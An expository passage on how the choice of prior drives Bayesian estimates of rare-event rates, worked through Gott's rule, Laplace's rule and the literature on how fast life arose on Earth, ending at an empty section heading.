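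Gott's argument treats the observed age as equivalent to one event. At a random moment while the thing is in progress, the time t since it started has density λe^(−λt), the same as the likelihood of one event at t, so the log-uniform prior gives Gott's rule. Caves replies that finding the thing in progress is already evidence that such things last a long time, and that weighting for this evidence cancels the extra factor of λ. Gott accepts the weighting when λ is known, but argues that an observer who does not know λ should still apply the log-uniform prior after finding the thing in progress, whereas Caves would apply any prior before taking that discovery into account.

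Caves agrees with Gott about cases where one can't identify any time scale, concluding that Gott's rule is then the best available. Gott cites an example from the philosophers Bradley Monton and Brian Kierland, in which an astronaut lands on a planet of geysers, each with a clock showing how long it has been erupting. Knowing nothing else, the astronaut should expect a geyser that has been erupting for ten years to outlast one that started ten minutes ago. But Caves thinks such ignorance is rare, because people usually know something about the relevant time scales, such as the length of a generation for political institutions.

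### Laplace's rule and the case of no events

Forecasters face the same choice when they estimate how often rare events happen. Many use Laplace's rule of succession, which starts from a uniform prior on the chance of success in each trial. After S successes in T trials, the rule gives a probability of (S+1)/(T+2) that the next trial succeeds. It requires a number of trials, but a period of time has no natural division into trials.

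Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, illustrate the problem with a region that has had no earthquakes for a decade. If the decade counts as one trial, the probability that the next decade will also be quiet is 2/3. If it counts as ten yearly trials, the probability is 11/21, or about 52%, and with ever shorter trials it approaches 1/2. The answers differ because a uniform prior on the chance of an earthquake per decade is not uniform on the chance per year.

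Sevilla and Erdil replace the trials with a constant rate and adopt the log-uniform prior for the same reason as Jaynes. After S events in a period T, the probability of no events in a further time t is (1+t/T)^(−S), which is the forecast formula with a = 0. If S is zero, the formula gives a probability of 1 that no event will happen, however long one waits. The posterior is then improper, because a period without events does not rule out rates close to zero.

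Sevilla and Erdil fix this by adding one "virtual success" to the record. If they added it only when S is zero, a record of no events would give the same forecast as a record of one, so they recommend adding it to every record of a fixed length. The exponent becomes −(S+1), which gives the same forecast as a uniform prior on λ, even though they argued for the log-uniform prior. They acknowledge that the virtual success makes slow rates artificially unlikely, so the rule gives poor guidance when there is reason to think that such events take a long time.

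When an analyst starts the observation period at a known event, the virtual success can decide the whole forecast. That event was certain to be in the record, so Sevilla and Erdil leave it out of the count. In one of their examples, a forecaster knows only that Chile last had an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more seven years ago, and wants the probability of another within the next seven and a half years. Their formula gives 51.7%. The record contains no earthquakes after the first, so n = 0 and the prior supplies the entire exponent. The Jeffreys prior for counts gives 30% from the same record, and as the prior's exponent a approaches zero, so does the probability of an earthquake.

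Kerman describes the same dependence in drug trials where no patient has had a particular adverse event. If the total time at risk is t, the posterior median of the rate is 0.69/t under the uniform prior and about 0.1/t under his neutral prior with a = 1/3. He regards such figures as essentially arbitrary unless the prior contains real information.

### Knowing only that the event has happened

So far, the time of the event has been known exactly. An analyst may instead know only that it happened before t. The probability of this is 1 − e^(−λt), which rises from zero toward 1 as λ increases. At λ = 5/t it is already 0.993, so rates of 5/t and 5,000/t fit the observation almost equally well.

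The exact time matters because it implies that nothing happened earlier, which makes fast rates improbable. Without that fact, the likelihood is flat at fast rates, so the posterior there has the same shape as the prior. The uniform prior, the log-uniform prior and the Jeffreys prior for counts all have an infinite total over fast rates, so their posteriors are improper unless the analyst chooses an upper bound.

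Under a uniform prior, the upper bound decides the estimate. With t = 1 and a prior from 0 to 10, the mean of λ is 5 before the data and 5.4 after. If the prior runs to 1,000, the mean is 500 before and 500.5 after. The estimate under a log-uniform prior also depends on the upper bound. With a lower bound of 0.001, raising the upper bound from 10 to 1,000 raises the posterior mean from 3.1 to 133.

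The next table shows how far each kind of record moves each prior. Each entry is the probability that λ is above 1 per Gyr. The priors have the same cut-offs as in the earlier comparison, 0.001 and 1,000 per Gyr.

| Prior | Before any data | After one event at exactly 1 Gyr | After one event some time in the first Gyr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 99.9% | 74% | 99.96% |
| Jeffreys, for counts | 97% | 57% | 99.2% |
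| Log-uniform | 50% | 37% | 89% |
| Inverse-uniform | 0.1% | 3.5% | 12% |

If the event's time is known exactly, the probability of a fast rate falls sharply under the two priors that favour fast rates, though the four posteriors still range from 3.5% to 74%. If the event is known only to have happened in the first billion years, the probability rises under all four priors, but only slightly under the uniform prior. An analyst who began with the uniform prior would report near-certainty that the rate is fast, having learned almost nothing from the event.

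The Jeffreys prior for yes-or-no records needs no upper bound because it falls off exponentially at fast rates. It assigns a 50% probability to at least one event within the observation period T, so a "yes" roughly doubles the probability of every rate fast enough to make a "yes" almost certain. The probability that λ exceeds 5/T rises from 5.2% to 10.4%, while the relative probabilities of rates above 5/T barely change.

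For the origin of life, the record is mostly of this weaker kind, since the oldest traces show only that life had begun by a certain date. Spiegel and Turner used such a date, and when they set a uniform prior from zero to 1,000 per Gyr, the cumulative posterior followed the prior almost exactly. Their likelihood also accounts for human observers being able to arise only where life began early enough, which changes its slow end but leaves its fast end flat.

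### One noisy estimate

The prior can still dominate the estimate after a single observation, even when the standard rules all recommend the same prior. Suppose an experiment gives an unbiased estimate of a treatment's effect θ, with normally distributed error and known standard error s. The Fisher information about θ is 1/s² for every value of θ, so Jeffreys's rule gives a uniform prior, as does the principle of indifference. The posterior is then normal, centred on the estimate, with standard deviation s.

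Yao and Gelman (2020), in *Holes in Bayesian Statistics*, consider an estimate one standard error, s, above zero. Most researchers would call this weak evidence, since the 95% interval runs from about −s to 3s. Yet under a flat prior, the posterior probability that θ is positive is 84%, which would justify betting on a positive effect at odds of five to one. They argue that anyone who regularly offered such bets on results this noisy would lose money.

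The 84% follows from the assumptions, so the objection must be to them. A flat prior gives overwhelming probability to effects many times larger than the standard error s. If the true effect is typically that large, an estimate of +s is unlikely to have the wrong sign. But researchers usually design studies only just large enough to detect the effect they expect, so Yao and Gelman think true effects tend to be about as large as s, and often smaller. They suggest that a normal prior centred on zero with standard deviation s may be more reasonable. With that prior, the probability of a positive effect is 76%, or odds of about three to one. If the prior's standard deviation is s/2, the probability is 67%, or two to one.

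Making the flat prior proper, with a very wide but finite range, barely changes the result. In the comments on *What's wrong with Bayes*, a blog post in which Gelman discusses the same example, one reader tried several wide priors, including one centred well below zero, and got a probability close to 84% each time. The reader thought the five-to-one odds were correct and described a case where they are. Someone measures an object that looks about an inch long with a gauge far more accurate than the eye, and the reading is one standard error above an inch. Before measuring, the person had no idea, at the scale of the gauge's errors, whether the object was longer or shorter than an inch, so five to one that it is longer is a fair bet.

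Gelman agreed in the discussion that a flat prior might be reasonable for someone willing to bet at the odds it implies. He objected to flat priors as a default, because researchers who use them seldom take those odds seriously enough to notice that they are wrong. The gauge and the treatment trial can produce identical data, a single reading one standard error above a reference value. They differ only in what was known beforehand about how far the truth was likely to be from that value.

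## Why did life's early start on Earth lead to opposite conclusions?

A person measuring an object with a gauge already knows its rough size. Nobody has comparable knowledge about abiogenesis, the origin of life from non-living matter, because chemists can't calculate how often it should happen. Between 1983 and 2012, several researchers tried to work out what life's early start on Earth implies.

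Turner's (2011) lecture slides, *A Bayesian Analysis of the Astrobiological Implications of the Rapid Emergence*, put the formation of Earth at 4.54 billion years ago and reasonably abundant water at about 4.3 billion. Impacts probably sterilised the surface around 3.85 to 4 billion years ago. Disputed chemical traces of life are about 3.7 to 3.8 billion years old, probable fossils about 3.5 billion and definite ones about 3.2 billion. Turner concludes that life may have appeared in much less than the few hundred million years these dates allow.

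### Carter's selection effect

The physicist Brandon Carter had already explained why one inhabited planet is weak evidence. In *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, Carter (1983) describes wheat disappearing from a barn. Mice and rats are equally plausible culprits, so the farmer sets a trap, and the first animal it catches is a mouse. The catch is little evidence for the mouse theory if the only trap available was an ordinary mousetrap, because a trap too small for rats would almost certainly have caught a mouse first under either theory. This is a selection effect, a bias that arises when an observer could have seen only some of the possible outcomes.

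Earth is like the mouse. Whether life arises on most habitable planets or on one in a trillion, the first planet people examine is their own, and it has life. This observation has probability 1 under both hypotheses, so the Bayes factor is 1 and the odds don't change. Finding life on a second planet, chosen at random, would be evidence that life is common.

Carter then noted that intelligent life took about 4 billion years to evolve on Earth, and that the Sun can keep conditions favourable for about 10 billion. The first figure depends on biology and the second on the physics of stars, so it is odd that they are so close. If intelligence typically evolved much faster than stars age, humans should have appeared long ago. If it typically took far longer than a star lasts, almost no planet would produce it, and the few that did would usually do so after much of the available time had passed.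 Humans fit the second case. Carter concluded that civilisations are very rare even if good planets are common, and that human evolution included one or two "hard" steps, which were improbable in the time available.

This argument relies on a property of slow processes that reappears in every later paper. Suppose a step takes 1,000 billion years on average and a planet has 10 billion years for it to happen. The step happens on about 1% of planets. On those planets, it is almost equally likely to happen at any time in the 10 billion years, so the average time is about 5 billion years. If the step were a thousand times slower, it would happen on about one planet in 100,000, but the average time on those planets would still be about 5 billion years. People who exist only because the step happened therefore can't work out from its date how slow the process was.

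If n hard steps all happen in a fixed order within a period τ, their average dates are evenly spaced, with step r at τr/(n+1) and the last step τ/(n+1) before the end. Carter (2007) used this in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* to revise the earlier count of hard steps. Climate models had lowered the estimate of Earth's remaining habitable time from about 5 billion years to about 1 billion. A gap of 1 billion years in a period of about 6 billion suggests between four and eight hard steps, with five or six fitting the fossil record best. The first may have been abiogenesis.

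The number of hard steps affects how surprising an early start is. If abiogenesis was the only hard step in 6 billion years, the chance that it fell within the first 0.2 billion is 0.2/6, or 3.3%. If it was the first of six, the chance that all six fell later is (1 − 0.2/6)⁶, or 82%, so the chance of such an early start is 18%. In Carter's model, an early origin is not very surprising even when abiogenesis is extremely improbable, because only planets with an early start have time for the other steps.

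### The lottery calculation

In *Does the Rapid Appearance of Life on Earth* (2002), Lineweaver and Davis argued that we can infer something about how common life is from how quickly it appeared on Earth, though not from its mere existence here. They modeled the origin of life as a daily lottery with an unknown chance q of winning on any one day.

A gambler who first wins a daily lottery on the third day was probably not playing one with one-in-a-thousand odds. Starting from a uniform prior on q, the chance of winning on any given day, Lineweaver and Davis calculated a 95% probability that q is between 0.06 and 0.80. If the gambler reports only having won at least once within three days, high values of q become plausible again and the result is a lower limit of 0.16. If the gambler is instead picked at random from a group who all won within 12 days, and turns out to have won within three,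 the lower limit drops to 0.12. Earth corresponds to this last gambler, because observers exist only on planets where life began.

For planets, a "day" is the longest time that life could have taken to appear once Earth became hospitable, which Lineweaver and Davis put at 600 million years. The winners are the planets on which life began within N such days. Among them, the fraction that won on the first day is

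q / (1 − (1 − q)^N).

Lineweaver and Davis illustrate this likelihood with planets of Earth's present age. If q is 0.30, 93% of the planets have life, and on 32% of those with life, it began within the first 600 million years. If q is 0.03, only 20% have life, and on 14% of those, it began that early. An early start is therefore more than twice as probable at the higher value. Reducing q further hardly changes the share of early starts, which is still about one in eight when q is one in a billion.

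The result depends on N, which measures how late life could have begun and still allowed anyone to be here now. If N = 1, life had to begin early for anyone to be here, so its early start provides no information. Lineweaver and Davis chose N = 2. The likelihood then simplifies to 1/(2 − q), and a uniform prior on q gives a 95% probability that q is above 0.068. The chance of life arising over two "days", or about 1.2 billion years, is 1 − (1 − q)², which is then above 13%. This is their headline figure for Earth-like planets older than about a billion years.

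Most of that 13% limit came from the prior. Before any data, a uniform prior on q gives a 95% probability that q is above 0.05, and so that the two-day chance is above 9.75%. The early start raised this limit to 13%. It could hardly have raised it more, because the likelihood, 1/(2 − q), rises only from 1/2 to 1 as q goes from 0 to 1. With a log-uniform prior on q between one in a million and 1, the probability that the two-day chance is below 13% is 81% before the data and 77% after, compared with 5% after the data under the uniform prior.

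Larger values of N make the data more informative because the likelihood of a very high q is N times that of a very low one. Lineweaver and Davis's short companion paper, *What can rapid terrestrial biogenesis tell us about life in the universe?*, gives lower limits on the chance of life arising over N "days" of 36% for N = 4 and 85% for N = 10. The uniform prior alone would give 19% and 40%, so the data contribute substantially at N = 10. But Lineweaver and Davis call estimates of N problematic.

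A critic soon argued that N is effectively 1, because evolution from the first organisms to humans took so many steps that life had to start quickly for anyone to be here now. Lineweaver and Davis (2003), in *On the Nonobservability of Recent Biogenesis*, replied that life had to start long ago, but not necessarily quickly. If life had taken a billion years longer to start, observers would have evolved a billion years later, on an Earth 5.6 billion years old.

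Lineweaver and Davis also drew on Robin Hanson's work on chains of steps with a deadline. Hanson found that the time left over at the end is about as long as the hardest steps took. Earth seems to have roughly 2 billion habitable years left, and abiogenesis took perhaps 0.1 billion. They inferred that abiogenesis was one of the easier steps, but called this only marginal new evidence because the ratio of the two times, about 20, could be as low as 2 or as high as a few million within the errors. The inference is also weaker because a hard step can happen early by chance. In Carter's six-step model, the first hard step comes within 0.1 billion years about 10% of the time.

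### Brewer's objection

Brewer replaced q with the average waiting time for abiogenesis, 1/λ, and treated the date of the origin as known. Life began 0.25 billion years after Earth became suitable, and 4.3 billion years have passed since then. The exponential density of the waiting time has to be cut off at the present and rescaled, because nobody could be here if life had not yet begun. With t for the observed wait and t₀ for the time up to the present, the likelihood is

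λe^(−λt) / (1 − e^(−λt₀)).

The likelihood peaks when the average wait is close to 0.25 billion years, so the data favour a fast process. For longer average waits, it falls and then levels off at 1/t₀, about a sixth of the peak. The observed date is almost equally probable, to within about 20%, whether the average wait is 10 billion years or 10 billion billion years.

Brewer used the log-uniform prior, which he calls the Jeffreys prior. It gives equal weight to each tenfold range of the average wait. Beyond about 10 billion years the likelihood is also nearly constant, so each further tenfold range adds about the same amount to the posterior. The total is therefore infinite, which is why Brewer could not normalise the posterior or state a credible interval.

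Lineweaver and Davis did obtain an interval, because their uniform prior on q gives long average waits so little weight that the total weight is finite. Brewer also points out that this prior gives q the same probability of lying between 0 and 0.02 as between 0.49 and 0.51, and so gives almost no probability to values such as one in a million.

Brewer describes this assumption as unintentional, but Lineweaver and Davis knew that they had a prior. The appendix to their 2002 paper states that the 95% limits are Bayesian intervals based on a uniform prior for q, and its summary describes the range from 0 to 1 as "maximum ignorance". They seem not to have tested whether the uniform prior expresses ignorance.

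The two papers agree that an early start favours life being common, but they disagree about how much. If life arises extremely slowly but did begin at some point in a 4.3-billion-year period, the chance that it began in the first 0.25 billion years is about 6%, or 1 in 17. So if life has arisen only once in the universe, its early start on Earth took some luck, but not a great deal.

### Spiegel and Turner's likelihood

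Brewer's likelihood needs an exact date for life's origin, whereas Spiegel and Turner assumed only that life had begun by the date of its oldest traces.

Let Δt₁ be the time from when Earth could first support abiogenesis to the oldest accepted evidence of life. Let Δt₂ be the time from the same starting point to the latest moment life could have begun and still produced, by now, people who wonder about its origin. If evolution needs at least a billion years to produce such people, life on a 4.5-billion-year-old planet must have begun by the time the planet was 3.5 billion years old. If conditions for abiogenesis ended sooner, the deadline is earlier.

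Now consider a large number of Earth-like planets that all have the same rate λ. By the formula for at least one event, life begins within Δt₁ on a fraction 1 − e^(−λΔt₁) of them, and within Δt₂ on a fraction 1 − e^(−λΔt₂). People can find themselves only on planets where life met the deadline. Since Δt₁ is shorter than Δt₂, every planet where life began within Δt₁ also met the deadline. So among the planets where people could find themselves, the share on which life began as early as it did here is

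P(data | λ) = (1 − e^(−λΔt₁)) / (1 − e^(−λΔt₂)).

This is the lottery formula in continuous time. Lineweaver and Davis's general version, for a gambler who won within n days out of N, is (1 − (1 − q)^n)/(1 − (1 − q)^N). Replacing (1 − q)^n with e^(−λΔt₁) and (1 − q)^N with e^(−λΔt₂) gives the same expression. The two papers therefore give the data the same likelihood at each rate, but they use different priors and different figures for the two times.

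The formula assumes that intelligence is equally likely to evolve no matter when life began before the deadline, though an early start probably helps. Spiegel and Turner point out that accounting for this would make the data less informative, because more observers would then be on planets where life began early. They also assume that our existence is not evidence about λ, which other authors dispute.

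For very slow rates, the formula's numerator is close to λΔt₁ and its denominator to λΔt₂, so λ cancels and the likelihood is close to the constant Δt₁/Δt₂. This matches Carter's point about slow processes. If life almost certainly began only once before the deadline, it is equally likely to have begun at any moment, and Δt₁/Δt₂ is the fraction of the available time that had passed. For very fast rates, both exponentials are close to zero and the likelihood is close to 1.

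With Δt₁ = 0.2 and Δt₂ = 3 billion years, the likelihood is 0.067 at a rate of 0.001 per Gyr, 0.076 at 0.1, 0.19 at 1 and 0.86 at 10, then rises to almost exactly 1 and stays there up to 1,000. It is nearly flat at low and high rates, with most of the rise between 0.1 and 10. Within each flat part, the posterior has the same shape as the prior. The heights of the two flat parts differ by a factor of Δt₂/Δt₁, here 15, which is the largest Bayes factor the data can give for a fast rate over a slow one.

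Spiegel and Turner tried four sets of values. In all four, Earth is 4.5 billion years old and life became possible when it was 0.5 billion years old. Times in the table are in billions of years. The last column shows the formula's result for a log-uniform prior between 0.001 and 1,000 per Gyr, under which the probability before the data is 50%.

| Parameter set | Earth's age at oldest evidence of life | Minimum time from first life to observers | Δt₁ | Δt₂ | Δt₂/Δt₁ | Posterior probability that λ < 1 |
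|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | 0.51 | 1 | 0.01 | 3.0 | 300 | 1% |
| Optimistic | 0.7 | 1 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 15 | 9% |
| Conservative, abiogenesis possible only until age 1.4 | 1.3 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 47% |
| Conservative, slow evolution | 1.3 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 47% |

By a common convention, a Bayes factor below 10 gives no strong reason to prefer either hypothesis. Only the hypothetical set is far above that threshold, and no direct evidence supports its assumption that life began within 10 million years. The optimistic set gives borderline support. Its Δt₁ of 0.2 billion years matches a more recent estimate. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) uses a date for the last common ancestor of all living things that is about 0.2 billion years after the first oceans.

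The optimistic set also allows observers to appear as little as a billion years after the first life, though on Earth they took almost four billion. As this minimum rises towards the time that evolution actually took, Δt₂ shrinks towards Δt₁, the likelihood approaches 1 for every value of λ, and the posterior approaches the prior. Nobody knows the right minimum, so Kipping later estimated the speed of evolution together with λ instead of fixing it.

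### Three priors, three answers

Spiegel and Turner combined this likelihood with a uniform prior on λ from 0 to 1,000 per Gyr, and with log-uniform and inverse-uniform priors from 0.001 to 1,000. The table shows what their formula gives for the optimistic set.

| Prior | Probability that λ > 1 before the data | Probability that λ > 1 after the data |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| Log-uniform | 50% | 91% |
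| Inverse-uniform | 0.1% | 0.6% |

Under the uniform and inverse-uniform priors, the posterior stays close to the prior because the likelihood is nearly constant where each prior puts most of its probability. The uniform prior puts 99% of its probability on rates above 10 per Gyr, where the likelihood is between 0.86 and 1. The inverse-uniform prior puts 99% on rates below 0.1 per Gyr, where the likelihood is between 0.067 and 0.076. The data change the log-uniform prior more because it puts substantial probability on both low and high rates, and the likelihood is more than ten times higher at the high rates.

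Spiegel and Turner made the same criticism of Lineweaver and Davis that Brewer had made, because a uniform prior on q is also nearly uniform in λ at slow rates. They consider the log-uniform prior the most appropriate of the three because it favors no particular scale. In his slides, Turner labels the uniform and inverse-uniform priors bad because they are informative. He labels the log-uniform prior good, but notes that it is improper.

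*On the Rate of Abiogenesis* (2018) describes their work as a significant advance, partly because the likelihood accounts for observers existing only where life succeeded. In Physics World's *Extraterrestrial life could be extremely rare* (2011), Lineweaver also called it an "important advance" and agreed that giving all rates equal probability is "probably too prescriptive on the result". He still wanted a more sophisticated prior and other kinds of data. He stressed that the answer depends heavily on how fast life formed once it could, and that fossils show only the latest date by which it had formed.

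### How the bounds decide the log-uniform result

The log-uniform prior gives a posterior with a finite total only because Spiegel and Turner limited the prior's range. Without those bounds, the flat parts of the likelihood would make the total infinite at both the slow and fast ends, whereas in Brewer's version it is infinite only at the slow end.

It is easy to see how the bounds enter. Under a log-uniform prior, the posterior probability of any range of rates is proportional to the area under the likelihood when one plots it against the natural logarithm of λ. For the optimistic set, the likelihood is close to 1/15 from the lower bound λ_min up to about 0.1 per Gyr and then starts to rise. The area below a rate of 1 is

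(1/15) ln(1/λ_min) + 0.11.

Above 1, the likelihood climbs to its maximum and stays there, so if the upper bound λ_max is well above 10, the area is

ln(λ_max) − 1.22.

With bounds of 0.001 and 1,000, both logarithms are 6.91, and the areas below and above λ = 1 per Gyr are 0.57 and 5.69. The probability that λ is below 1 per Gyr is therefore 0.57/6.26, or 9.1%.

Spiegel and Turner report about 12% for this probability, but their formula and parameters give 9.1%. The cumulative probability reaches 12% only at a rate of about 2 per Gyr. The discrepancy has little effect on their argument, because reasonable changes to the bounds change the probability much more.

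They considered three lower bounds on the rate. If every star has one Earth-like planet, a rate of 10⁻³ per Gyr means life arises roughly once per 200 stars, 10⁻¹¹ roughly once in our galaxy, and 10⁻²² roughly once in the observable universe. The next table applies the formula to each lower bound, with the upper bound still at 1,000.

| Lower bound (per Gyr) | P(λ < 1) before the data | P(λ < 1) after the data | Posterior median of λ | 95% lower limit on λ |
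|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 50% | 9.1% | 44 | 0.1 |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 79% | 24% | 24 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻²² | 88% | 38% | 10 | 10⁻¹⁹ |

The data lower the probability of a slow rate in every row, but the remaining probability depends on the lower bound the analyst chose for the prior. With a lower bound of about 10⁻³⁶ per Gyr, slow and fast rates end up equally probable. As the bound approaches zero, the probability of a slow rate approaches 100%.

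The upper bound matters as well. At a rate of 1,000 per Gyr, life arises after a million years on average. A chemist might find that absurdly quick and set the limit at 10 per Gyr, an average wait of 100 million years. With a lower bound of 10⁻³, this change raises the probability that λ is below 1 from 9.1% to 34%. Life's early start doesn't help to choose between these bounds, and neither does claiming ignorance of the order of magnitude, since someone ignorant of the scale would have no reason to stop at any of them.

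### Weak data and a flat likelihood

In these calculations the prior decides the answer for two different reasons, and they need different remedies.

The conclusions differ partly because one planet supplies too little evidence to outweigh the prior. On the optimistic figures, the early start can shift the odds between a fast rate and a slow one by a factor of at most 15. The inverse-uniform prior gives odds of 1,000 to 1 that λ is below 1 per Gyr, and a factor of 15 can't overcome that. Three independent observations of the same strength could, since together they could shift the odds by as much as 15³, or 3,375. With enough such data, analysts who started with the uniform and inverse-uniform priors would agree on whether λ is large or small.

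Within each flat part of the likelihood, the data give no evidence at all for one rate over another. A rate of 10⁻³ per Gyr would give our galaxy an enormous number of inhabited planets, while a rate of 10⁻²² might leave Earth as the only one in the observable universe. The likelihood is 0.067 at both rates, so the Bayes factor between them is 1, and the odds between them are the same before and after the data, whatever prior the analyst chooses.

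More precise dating of the first life lowers the likelihood of slow rates relative to fast ones, but it doesn't help distinguish one slow rate from another either. In the hypothetical set, where life begins within 10 million years, the data favour fast rates over slow ones by a factor of 300, and the probability that λ is below 1 drops to 1%. Yet the Bayes factor between λ = 10⁻³ and λ = 10⁻²² is still 1.

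An exact date would remove the flat part at the fast end but not the one at the slow end, which comes from the selection effect and also remains in Brewer's version. Making a slow process slower reduces the numbers of planets with early life and with any observers in the same proportion. To tell slow rates apart, researchers would need a fact that their own existence does not guarantee, such as a form of life with a separate origin.

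This explains the pattern in the table of lower bounds. The posterior median depends mostly on the comparison between fast and slow rates, which the data inform, so it changes by less than a factor of five from the first row to the last. The 95% lower limit lies on the flat part, so it falls with the prior's lower bound through 18 orders of magnitude.

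## Can comparing a fast origin of life with a slow one avoid the prior?

The early start does at least favour fast rates over slow ones. Building on this, Kipping asked in 2020 how many times more probable Earth's record is if life typically starts quickly than if it typically starts slowly. This is a narrower question than how high the rate is, and Kipping argued that people with very different priors should agree on the answer.

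### A second rate, for the evolution of intelligence

Spiegel and Turner fixed the time that evolution needs to produce observers. Kipping instead treats evolution as a second Poisson process, which begins once life exists and has its own unknown rate, λ_I. The process ends when observers appear who can date old rocks and forecast Earth's climate, since only they could do the calculation. The exact moment hardly matters, because the first hominids and the first radio broadcasts are millions of years apart, while the whole process took billions.

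Let t_L be the wait for life and t_I the further wait for observers. Both must fit within T, the period during which Earth can support observers, so

p(t_L, t_I | λ, λ_I) ∝ λ λ_I e^(−λt_L − λ_I t_I), for t_L + t_I < T.

Kipping starts the clock 4.404 billion years ago, when zircon crystals give evidence of liquid water. It stops 0.9 billion years from now, when the brightening Sun will have drawn down so much carbon dioxide that plants die out. That makes T 5.304 billion years.

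Nobody knows either wait exactly. If the first evidence of life dates from a time t′ after the clock starts, life began between 0 and t′. If s is the time from that evidence to today, evolution took between s and s + t′. Integrating the density over both ranges gives the likelihood of the two rates.

Kipping used two dates for the first evidence of life. Microfossils from western Australia, which Kipping treats as undisputed, are 3.465 billion years old, so t′ is 0.939 billion years. Disputed carbon isotope ratios in a 4.1-billion-year-old zircon reduce t′ to 0.304 billion years. With the isotope date, the likelihood peaks at an average wait for life of 46 million years. A rate ten times higher has 99.4% of the peak likelihood, and a rate ten times lower has 53%.

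### The Bayes factor between two extremes

Kipping then compares only the extremes, in which each process is either very fast or very slow. He excludes fast evolution of intelligence because it would have produced observers long ago. The remaining comparison is between fast and slow abiogenesis, with slow evolution in both cases.

The probabilities at these extremes come from simple geometry. If both processes are very slow but both finished within T, every pair of waits that adds up to less than T is equally likely. On a graph of t_L against t_I, these pairs fill a triangle of area T²/2. The pairs that match the record fill a square with sides of length t′, so the record has probability 2t′²/T². If life starts almost at once, only evolution's duration is uncertain. It is equally likely to take any value up to T, so the record has probability t′/T. Dividing the second probability by the first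 gives

Bayes factor for fast over slow = T/(2t′).

Part of the square can stick out beyond the edge of the triangle, where observers would appear only after the biosphere had collapsed. The full formula in Kipping's 2025 paper covers this case:

- T/(2t′), if T ≥ 2t′ + s
- Tt′ / (4(T − s)t′ − 2t′² − (T − s)²), if T < 2t′ + s.

The second line in the 2020 paper has 2t′ where it should have 2t′², which would change the microfossil result from 2.8 to 3.0. That line is needed only because the model lets the two waits vary separately. In reality they must add up to the 4.404 billion years that have passed, and with that constraint the result is T/(2t′) in both cases.

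The 2025 paper adds two dates. Stromatolites in Greenland, which are layered structures built by microbes, are 3.7 billion years old. A 2024 study dated the last universal common ancestor (LUCA), the population from which all living organisms descend, to 4.2 billion years ago.

| Earliest evidence of life | Billion years ago | t′ (billion years) | Bayes factor, fast over slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microfossils | 3.465 | 0.939 | 2.8 |
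| Stromatolites | 3.7 | 0.7 | 3.8 |
| Carbon isotopes | 4.1 | 0.304 | 8.7 |
| LUCA | 4.2 | 0.204 | 13.0 |

Only the LUCA date gives a Bayes factor above 10, the threshold Kipping uses for strong evidence. That threshold comes from a scale by Jeffreys, for which Kipping cites Kass and Raftery. Kass and Raftery also proposed their own scale, on which strong evidence starts at 20 and the LUCA date's 13 would count only as "positive".

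Kipping presents these factors as minimums because a faster evolution of intelligence would raise them. Averaging over λ_I instead of fixing it at the slow extreme gives factors of 9.5 for the isotopes and 3.1 for the microfossils. The choice between two priors for λ_I barely affects these figures. Kipping found odds of only about 3 to 2 that intelligence would rarely evolve again.

The factor of 13 also doesn't depend much on the other inputs. Some climate models give the biosphere another 1.8 billion years, which raises the factor to 15. No choice of T brings it below 11.3, or below 10.8 if the two waits must add up to the present. Even if an unknown civilisation had already existed in the Cambrian period, 535 million years ago, the factor would be at least 10.0. If life began on Mars, which may have had oceans earlier than Earth, it would be at least 9.0.

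The most important assumption is that intelligence takes a single step after abiogenesis. Kipping's minimum holds only if this is true. Carter's model has five or six hard steps, which makes an early start less surprising. If observers have just appeared, the chance that a slow abiogenesis fell in the first 0.204 billion years is 4.6% with one hard step after it and 21% with five. Repeating Kipping's calculation with five later steps lowers the Bayes factor from 13 to about 4.8.

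### What the factor leaves out

The factor does not depend on a prior, because each extreme fixes the probability of the data, but it must still be multiplied by someone's prior odds to give the probability of a fast origin. Someone who thinks a slow origin 100 times more probable than a fast one has odds of 1 to 100 for a fast origin. Multiplying by 13 gives 13 to 100, or a probability of 11.5%. Someone who began with even odds would reach 93%.

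Kipping stated in 2020 that the Bayes factor equals the odds only if neither hypothesis is favoured beforehand. The 2025 paper nevertheless describes its result as "odds" of 13 to 1 in favour of rapid abiogenesis, which assumes even starting odds. That assumption needs its own defence, because a chemist might have reasons to expect a slow process.

Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, also compares two extremes, but uses different evidence, the existence of life on Earth. Whitmire defends considering only the extremes with an idea that Carter also used, that two times with unrelated causes, here chemistry and the Sun, are rarely close. For example, only 38 of about 3,000 radioactive half-lives are within a factor of ten of Earth's orbital period. Whitmire's Bayes factor is above 10, which gives a probability of a fast origin above 0.91, again "assuming equal priors".

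The half-lives support the claim that the wait for life is probably either much shorter or much longer than a planet's habitable lifetime. They don't make the two possibilities equally probable or determine how much longer a long wait would be.

Kipping's Bayes factor doesn't settle this either. The record has the same probability, 2t′²/T², at every very slow rate, so the Bayes factor between any two such rates is 1. It is also 1 under Spiegel and Turner's likelihood and in the simplified version of Kipping's model that Brewer and colleagues examine.

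### The case for a prior on f

Kipping also wanted a full posterior for the rate, which does need a prior. Power-law priors on λ, such as the uniform and log-uniform priors, need bounds. To try to set these without judgement, Kipping considered f = 1 − e^(−λT), the fraction of reruns of Earth's history in which life would arise at least once within T.

Kipping required the prior to be fair, meaning that it gives even odds that f is above 1/2, and unbiased, meaning that its average value of f is 1/2. The log-uniform prior meets both conditions if its upper bound is (ln 2)²/(T²λ_min), where λ_min is the lower bound. Only one other power law does, with density proportional to about λ^(−0.71), but Kipping rejected it because it cannot include rates above about 1.5 per Gyr.

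The two conditions do not fix the lower bound, λ_min. A lower bound of 10⁻³ per Gyr gives an upper bound of 17 per Gyr, while a lower bound of 10⁻⁶ gives 17,000. The posteriors for these two choices differed so much that Kipping called power-law priors "simply unacceptable" as objective priors for this problem.

Kipping's alternative was the Jeffreys prior for a yes-or-no record, expressed as a density over f:

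p(f) = 1/(π√(f(1 − f))).

The Jeffreys prior is symmetrical about 1/2, so it is both fair and unbiased. Haldane's prior is also symmetrical, but Kipping ruled it out because its posterior is improper. The defence of the Jeffreys prior is that it favours neither optimists nor pessimists and needs no bounds, so the analyst has nothing to choose.

### What the Jeffreys prior on f assumes

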